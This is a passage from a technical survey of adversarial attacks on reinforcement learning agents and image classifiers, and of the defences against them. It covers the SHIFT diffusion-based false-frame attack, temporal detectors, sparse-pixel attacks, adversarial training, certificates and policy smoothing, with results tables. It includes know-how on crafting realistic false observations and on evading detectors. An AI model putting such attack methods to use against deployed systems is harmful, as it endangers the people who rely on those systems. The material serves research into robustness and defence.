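Illusory attacks have been tested on observations of at most 17 numbers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, say that the method does not scale to images, and propose SHIFT, an attack that does. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create screens that could plausibly follow the previous ones but lead the victim to a bad action.

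SHIFT has two versions because a false frame can be consistent with either the true history or the history the victim has already been shown. SHIFT-O uses the true history. If a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, SHIFT-O may show the real street with the pedestrians removed. The false frame is close to the real one, but the pedestrians vanish from one frame to the next. SHIFT-I uses the history the victim has been shown, so it might make the car appear to have already passed the crossing. Its false frames are consistent with each other, but they increasingly differ from reality, so a single true frame would reveal the attack.

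According to Sun and colleagues, an attack can have only two of three properties: changing what the scene means, agreeing with the observed history, and staying close to the truth. Ordinary attacks that make tiny pixel changes have the last two, but they cannot change the scene's meaning by, for example, removing a pedestrian.

They also ran SHIFT with an attack frequency of 25%, choosing frames where the gap between the victim's highest and lowest Q-values was large. The table gives average returns over ten runs for an undefended DQN.

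| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, 100% | SHIFT-O, 25% | SHIFT-I, 100% | SHIFT-I, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 6.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 | 55.0 | −318 | −326 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 10.0 |

SHIFT-I is not sparse at all by the usual definition of attack rate, although it seems to lose almost none of its effect when it attacks only 25% of the frames. That 25% counts only the frames where it steers the victim towards a bad action. In between, it keeps replacing the real screen with imaginary ones, because switching back would make the sequence inconsistent. SHIFT-O does return the true screen between attacks, and it loses much of its effect.

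SHIFT's requirement that a screen agree with the history is also weaker than the KL limit, because a screen qualifies if it has any chance of following the earlier ones. If a new enemy has a 5% chance of appearing at each step, an attacker could show one appearing ten steps in a row. Each step would be possible, but the whole sequence would occur by chance about once in ten trillion tries.

The measurements of stealth are not very convincing either. Sun and colleagues checked whether each screen agreed with the history by measuring its distance from the previous screen. A frozen screen would score a perfect zero on this measure, even if the victim's actions should have changed it. In Freeway, SHIFT's two versions scored 0.84 and 0.89 (in thousandths), no better than rotating every screen by one degree, which scored 0.80. SHIFT did much better on a test of whether single frames looked realistic,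 but that test used the same network that had guided SHIFT in generating them.

### Detectors that use the whole sequence

A detector that checks frames one at a time can miss an attack spread across a sequence. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its attack against two detectors designed for adversarial examples. In most cases, they caught simpler attacks more than 70% of the time, but they were significantly less successful against the new attack, with detection rates such as 45% and 43%. These results leave open whether a detector that compared successive frames would have caught it.

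Lin, Liu and colleagues built a detector of that kind in 2017. According to Franzmeyer and colleagues, it predicts the current frame from the past and compares the actions the policy would choose for the predicted frame with those it actually chooses. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers later designs, including one that checks whether movement across the screen is continuous.

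*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes earlier benchmarks for using only independent noise at every step or fixed changes, such as different gravity. The leading detectors failed when the disturbances were correlated over time.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander controlled by a DQN. None of the faults came from an attacker, but some resemble attacks. Each detector's score is how often it rated a faulty moment as more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The best detector, which averaged 0.874, predicts the next state from the current state and action, as in the illusory attack experiments. A detector that summarises short windows of the sequence came second with 0.839, while one that measures how far observations lie from the normal average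 scored 0.649.

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors, several of which found noisy or missing sensor readings almost perfectly. Delayed observations, which are real but old, were much harder to find. A detector that checks each state separately cannot detect them, and even the best of the eight did only moderately well. The researchers added the delay to finished recordings, so the policy never reacted to the old data as it would in a real attack.

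They also found that comparing late, faulty moments with early, clean ones can make a detector look better than it is. One method scored well on that comparison, but its score fell to 0.539 when the clean moments came from the same point in the episode, because it had mostly been detecting that time had passed.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask when detection is possible at all. Their attacker takes over the controls and feeds the victim a simulated environment, which it has learned by watching the real one. The victim has no model of the environment, only its learned Q-values. For every state and action, it averages the difference

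Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

over all its visits, where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. In the real environment, this average should end up close to zero. If the attacker's simulation leads to slightly better or worse states than the real environment would, the average drifts.

Let e be the largest error in the victim's Q-values and Φ the smallest drift that the attacker's mistakes cause for any state and action. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed in the long run if

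νΦ > 2(1 + γ)e

where ν is the share of time under attack. The outcome therefore depends on whether the victim or the attacker has learned the environment better. An attacker with a perfect model has Φ = 0 and escapes, just like a perfect illusory attack. Attacking only 10% of the time means that the victim's Q-values have to be ten times as accurate, so an attacker who strikes rarely is harder to detect. (The formula spreads the attacks evenly over all states, which doesn't fit an attacker who waits for critical moments.)

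Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the victim's required learning time grows in proportion to the attacker's, with a constant of proportionality that includes the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. This factor is about 9 in their experiment, a random walk over 11 positions with γ = 0.4, but about 4 million at γ = 0.99, a common value in games.

The guarantee also requires enough visits for the averages to converge. The critical point attack crashed a simulated car by altering one frame, which gives the victim too little data to average.

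## Defences for classifiers and for policies

Every defence assumes some limit on the attacker. Training a classifier on faint changes to the whole image may do little to protect it against large changes to a few pixels. Similarly, defending a policy's individual decisions may not protect its return, the total reward it collects over time.

### What L-infinity training does against a few pixels

Adversarial training, the most common defence, attacks the training images while the model learns and teaches it to label the results correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as

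minimise over θ the average of [max over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L is computed with them. The choice of permitted δ determines what the model learns to resist, and most published models use an L-infinity or L2 limit.

These models resist sparse attacks poorly. Under the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble with 20 changed pixels, the nine L-infinity- and L2-trained CIFAR-10 models in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* kept only 4.7% to 13.7% accuracy. An ordinary network was already down to 0.1% with ten pixels, so the training does help, but not nearly enough. On ImageNet, the ensemble left these percentages of images correctly classified:

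| Model | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 17.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (Salman) | 19.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (Wong) | 16.9 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity training (Salman) | 11.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| XCiT vision transformer, L-infinity training | 46.1 | 28.4 | 14.7 |

L-infinity adversarial training made almost no difference to how well a ResNet-50 withstood 20-pixel attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversarially trained models because they are usually less accurate on clean images. The adversarially trained vision transformer did much better, but the benchmark has no ordinarily trained version of it, so the advantage could come from the architecture rather than the training.

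A linear classifier shows why protection against L-infinity attacks doesn't carry over to sparse attacks. Suppose the margin is 1 and every value starts at 0.5. Classifier A has 3,072 weights of 0.01, and classifier B has ten weights of 3 and ignores all other values. An L-infinity attacker with a limit of 8/255 can lower the margin by 8/255 times the sum of the weights, which is 0.96 for A and 0.94 for B, so neither prediction changes. A sparse attacker needs to alter more than 200 values to change A's prediction, but only one to change B's.

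L-infinity robustness limits the sum of the weights, while robustness to k changed values requires a limit on the k largest. L-infinity training therefore does not favour A over B.

### Training on sparse attacks

The direct remedy is to train on sparse attacks. Zhong, Huang and Liu did this in two ways, both using Sparse-PGD as the attack. Their sAT method trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. Their sTRADES method trains it on clean images and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's output. For the networks tested here, the attack could change 120 pixels during training, about 12% of a CIFAR-10 image.

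The table shows how many images each network still classified correctly when various attacks could change 20 pixels. GreedyPixel, also in the benchmark, changes pixels one at a time in a fixed order based on the gradient on the clean image.

| Attack | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, better run | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| Sigma-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| GreedyPixel | 73.5% | 83.3% |
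| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| Ensemble and GRS combined | 31.9% | 56.3% |

A network is likely to do well against the attack it trained on, so a careful evaluator would also try others, including one that checks each change, such as Sparse-RS or GRS. These attacks expose a weakness that PGD0, sigma-zero and GreedyPixel would have missed. Those three choose pixels by gradient, as the training attack does, so they would all have seemed to confirm the network's high score.

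Training can reduce the loss under Sparse-PGD by making the network resist changes to any pixels or by making the gradient point to the wrong pixels. Both seem to have happened with sAT and sTRADES. Late in the search, proposals guided by the gradient improved the attack 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as random ones on nine other CIFAR-10 models, but only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often on sAT and sTRADES.

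The remaining robustness is far better than L-infinity or L2 training provides. The combined attacks left 56.3% of images correctly classified on sTRADES, compared with at most 11.1% on the nine other models. However, the attacks in these tests could change only 20 pixels, so the results don't measure how either network would do against the 120-pixel attacks used in training.

### Certificates from random ablation

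A robust accuracy measured by attacks can always fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate instead proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the label. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by hiding most of the image:

1. Make many copies of the image, and in each copy keep r pixels chosen at random.
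2. Replace the other pixels with a code that means "no information".
3. Classify each copy with a network trained on such copies.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

If an attacker changes k of the N pixels, a copy that keeps none of them is identical to a copy of the clean image, so its vote can't change. The share of copies that keep at least one changed pixel is

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r)

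where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from N. Even if the attacker controls the vote of every such copy, the correct label loses at most a share Δ of the votes. It still wins if its original share minus Δ is above one half.

For a CIFAR-10 image with N = 1,024, r = 50 and k = 5, the fraction is

(974 · 973 · 972 · 971 · 970) / (1,024 · 1,023 · 1,022 · 1,021 · 1,020) ≈ 0.778

so Δ is about 22.2%. If 80% of the clean copies vote for the correct label, at least 57.8% still do after any five-pixel attack, and the label is safe. With seven changed pixels, the guaranteed share is 50.4%. With eight it is 46.9%, and the certificate fails.

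This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds the pixels, what colours the attacker gives them, or whether the attacker knows the defence. But the certificate requires a classifier that works with very little of the image. At r = 50, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 13 pixels. Certifying 20 would mean keeping at most 34 pixels per copy, about 3% of the picture. In practice, the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, so each certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, and every prediction requires many runs of the network.

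Levine and Feizi certified more than half of their MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels, or about 0.03% of a 224 by 224 image. These certificates are lower bounds, so an image without one isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### Detecting a batch of attacked images

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to notice that an attack is under way. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test a batch of incoming images against a reference set of clean ones. They look for two differences in the features that the classifier computes just before its output:

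- Attacked images may be more spread out or more tightly clustered than clean ones.
- Small random noise may change the features of attacked images in a different way, since many attacked images lie close to a decision boundary.

The detector combines both differences into one score. To set the threshold, it pools the reference and incoming images, then repeatedly splits them at random and recomputes the score. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises an alarm if the original score is higher than 95% of the recomputed ones.

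On CIFAR-10, USAD detected essentially every batch of 50 images when Sparse-PGD had attacked all 50, whether the attack changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels. This is a strong result for a detector that never trained on sparse attacks. However, with an L-infinity attack of 4/255 on only some of the images, USAD flagged 90.0% of batches with 20 attacked images and 35.0% of batches with 10. An attacker who needs a single error could probably hide one attacked image among 49 clean ones.

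Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector and tries to keep its score low, again under the L-infinity limit. USAD still caught 81.8% of fully attacked batches of ten images and 99.8% of batches of 20. Using both differences mattered, because the detection rate of a detector based only on the spread of features fell from 100% to 18.6% with ten images. The iterative attacks under an L-infinity limit ran for only five steps, and an attacker who used more might do better. Zhou and colleagues report no such test for sparse attacks, so the Sparse-PGD result covers only attackers who ignore the detector.

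USAD can be applied to video by treating frames as a batch. In a small test on 65 clips of two human activities, it detected a sparse attack in 81.5% of cases, with no false alarms. Each test compared attacked frames with clean frames from the same class of activity. A defender of a policy has no such matched reference. USAD detects any change in distribution that affects its score, so it could raise a false alarm when the policy reaches a new level of a game and its observations change without any attack.

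### Making a policy's actions harder to change

Adding attacked inputs to the training data works much less well for policies than for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tried it in 2020 on the simulated robot Hopper by attacking half of the training steps. The resulting policy earned a reward of 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO. A policy gathers its own training data, so an attack that makes the robot fall early also prevents the policy from learning what comes later.

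Their alternative lets the policy train on true observations but adds a penalty if a small change to the observation could change the action. This follows from their bound on lost return, which shrinks as the policy's actions become harder to change. For DQN, the penalty sums the following quantity over the states in a training batch:

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) of [max over a ≠ a* of Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

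Here a* is the policy's preferred action in the true state s, and B(s) is the set of observations the attacker may show. The penalty stops falling once a* beats every other action by at least c on every permitted observation. This is a margin requirement with a* as the correct label.

For PPO with continuous actions, the penalty measures how far an attacker can move the average action, relative to the policy's randomness. Both this distance and its gradient are zero at the true observation, so an ordinary gradient search can't move from that point. Zhang and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the search.

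In both cases, training has to find the worst observation in B(s). A gradient search may miss it, but a convex relaxation replaces the network with a simpler approximation that gives an upper bound on the penalty, so reducing the bound also limits the true worst case. The table gives average Atari scores without an attack and under a ten-step gradient attack that can change each pixel by at most 1/255.

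| Game | Attacks in training | Penalty, gradient search | Penalty, relaxation | Actions certified with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 → 0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |

The relaxation also certifies single actions by proving that no permitted change to the current observation can alter them. In Pong, it certified every action in the test episodes, so no permitted attack could have changed their scores. In BankHeist, it certified 98.4% of actions. If certification were independent from one step to the next, only about 20% of stretches of 100 actions would be fully certified. After one uncertified action, the game may enter states that the certificate doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues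 therefore consider it impossible to certify reward with this approach for most reinforcement learning tasks.

The penalty version with gradient search also scored 21 in Pong under attack. It may be just as robust, but none of its actions were certified, so this is unproven.

The penalty also helped simulated robots. Under the strongest of five attacks, a Humanoid policy earned a reward of 6,074 with the penalty and 884 without it. A Hopper policy still lost much of its reward with the penalty, earning 1,403, compared with 733 without it. A year later, Zhang and colleagues introduced an attack that learns to plan, which reduced the rewards of such policies further.

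All these tests used L-infinity limits. The theory allows any set B(s), including the set of all screens that differ from the true one in at most four pixels, but Zhang and colleagues did not train or test a policy with such a set. The results for classifiers suggest that protection against L-infinity attacks may not extend to attacks that change only a few pixels.

### Training against a learned attacker

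The penalty can't help a victim like the one in the grid world, which failed because it treated false observations as true. Such a policy has to account for possibly false observations.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA:

1. Freeze the victim and train an attacker to minimise its return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the victim on the altered observations.
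3. Repeat both steps.

Once the attacker is frozen, it acts like a faulty sensor with fixed behaviour, so the victim faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best action can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one. ATLA can therefore use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the episode. The recurrent version was more robust than versions without memory, and combining it with the 2020 penalty gave the best results in some of the four robot tasks.

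Memory also matters because a policy without it may have to accept a lower return from one state to get a higher return from another. In the three-state environment where random actions always return 50, a policy that always takes the first action returns 0 from the first state under the best attack but 100 from the other two, so which policy is better depends on where the episode starts. Zhang and colleagues proved that no memoryless policy in this environment is best from every state.

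Alternating training can also cycle, because the victim trains against only the latest attacker. Suppose one attacker makes a robot lean left and another makes it lean right. A victim that compensates for the first attacker has a return of 90 against it and 20 against the second. These returns are reversed for a victim that compensates for the second attacker. Each new attacker exploits the current victim, and the next victim loses its defence against the previous attacker. If the defender instead picks one of the two victims at random before each episode, the expected return is 55 against either attacker.

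Liang and colleagues proposed GRAD alongside their limit on how fast a perturbation can change. GRAD treats attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game and keeps a collection of policies for each side. At each stage, it finds the best mixture of each side's existing policies, trains a new policy for each side against the opponent's mixture, and adds the new policies to the collections. Liang and colleagues report that GRAD was more robust than earlier defences on simulated control tasks, both with and without the limit. But training many policies takes even more computation than ATLA, which Sun and Zheng already consider too computationally demanding for Atari games played from pixels.

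### Choosing actions under doubt

Sun and Zheng object to the mismatch in the penalty approach, which chooses actions from true observations during training and from altered ones in use. Their pessimistic Q-learning chooses from altered observations in both:

π(ŝ) = the action a with the largest value of [min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a)]

The policy considers every true state that could have produced the observation ŝ and picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose a robot observes that it is at position 5, but it could really be at 4, 5 or 6. Moving right has Q-values of 10, 8 and −20 in these positions, and waiting has a Q-value of 3 in all of them. The policy waits, because moving right has a worst case of −20.

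This caution hurts performance if the robot really is at position 5, so the policy uses its history to rule out impossible states. It keeps a set of states the robot might be in. After each action, it works out which states could come next and keeps only those consistent with the new observation. If the robot could not have reached position 6 from any state in the previous set, the worst case for moving right becomes 8, and the policy moves. Computing this set exactly is infeasible for robots and images, so a recurrent network approximates it.

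For Atari games, they also train a diffusion model on valid screens and use it to remove the attacker's changes before the policy acts. The defender doesn't need to know how large those changes can be. However, the method relies on attacked screens looking invalid, which they usually do after small pixel changes but not after SHIFT, an attack that produces realistic false screens. Sun, Liu and colleagues report that SHIFT broke existing defences, including the most sophisticated ones. They attribute much of those defences' earlier success to being tested against attacks that barely changed what the screen showed.

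### Certifying the return of an episode

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an image and taking a vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the correct label wins with probability p. If an attacker changes the image by at most B in L2 size, the label's new probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. The proof uses the fact that the attacker chooses the change before the noise is drawn, so the attack only moves the centre of the noise distribution.

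For a policy, however, the noise in the first frame affects the first action, which affects the next state. An attacker who sees that state can base the next change on it, so later changes depend on earlier noise. As a result, the observations across the episode no longer follow a bell curve with a shifted centre. Certifying each frame separately gives no bound on the return after the first changed action.

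Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) solved this in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy receives fresh noise at every step, and the attacker has one budget for the whole episode:

‖δ_1‖₂² + ‖δ_2‖₂² + … ≤ B²

In the worst case, an attacker who adapts to earlier steps can provably do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget on a fixed change in the first step. The formula for classifiers therefore also applies to any event in the episode, such as the return reaching a given level.

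Suppose a noisy policy plays for up to three points. Without an attack, it wins at least one with probability 0.99, at least two with probability 0.95, and all three with probability 0.80. The expected number of points is the sum of these probabilities, 2.74. For any attacker with B = σ, the formula gives lower bounds of 0.91, 0.74 and 0.44 on the three probabilities, so the expected number is at least 2.09.

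The guarantee starts from the noisy policy's performance, which may already be worse than the original policy's. It is also weak against sparse attacks. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1, so doing this in six frames requires B of about 2.45. To keep an event that has probability 0.95 without an attack above one half, σ would have to be about 1.5, which would overwhelm a screen whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

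Franzmeyer and colleagues tested smoothing and ATLA against attacks on observations in their study of illusory attacks. At the smaller of two size limits, smoothing improved the victims' performance by 61% on average and ATLA improved it by 10%. At the larger limit, four times the smaller, the improvements fell to 15% and 8%. If these are relative gains, the victims may still earn very little reward. In CartPole, for example, the learned illusory attack left a reward of 11, which a 61% gain would raise to about 18.

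### Limits on attacked frames

The defences for policies limit the attacker in these ways:

| Defence | Limit on the attacker | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changeable actions | Size of change per frame | Some single actions |
| ATLA | Size of change per frame | Nothing |
| GRAD | Size per frame, with or without a limit on change between frames | Nothing |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Size of change per frame | A bound on the cost of pessimism |
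| Policy smoothing | Total L2 size over the episode | Expected return |

None of these defences trains or certifies a policy against an attacker who can alter only a limited number of frames, and no published defence against observation attacks appears to do either. A policy that withstands small changes to every frame also withstands them in a few, because an attacker who can change every frame can also leave some unchanged. But such a policy may be more cautious than necessary when nearly all its observations are unaltered. It also has no protection against large changes to a few frames, like those in the critical point attack.

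The total budget B in policy smoothing indirectly limits the number of frames an attacker can alter. If each altered frame has an L2 change of e, the attacker can alter up to (B/e)² frames. Changing every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame by 1/255 gives e ≈ 0.33, so a budget of B = 1 allows nine altered frames. If the attacker instead changes one pixel per frame from black to white, the same budget allows one.

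GRAD could probably train against a frame limit directly. Its attacker's options at each step already depend on earlier changes, as they would under a frame limit. The attacker would need to take the number of attacks left as an input, as in the budgeted recursion.

Random ablation suggests a possible certificate. Suppose the policy ignores each new frame with probability q, independently of everything so far, and acts from memory when it does. An attacker who alters at most k frames can adapt to the whole history but can't predict which frames the policy will ignore next. With probability at least q^k, the policy ignores every altered frame, and the episode then goes exactly as it would have gone without the attack. The expected return therefore falls by at most

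(1 − q^k) · (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

whatever the attacker does to those frames. With q = 0.9, this is 19% of the range for two altered frames and 47% for six. With q = 0.99, it is only 6% for six frames, but at 15 decisions per second the policy would then see the game about once every seven seconds.
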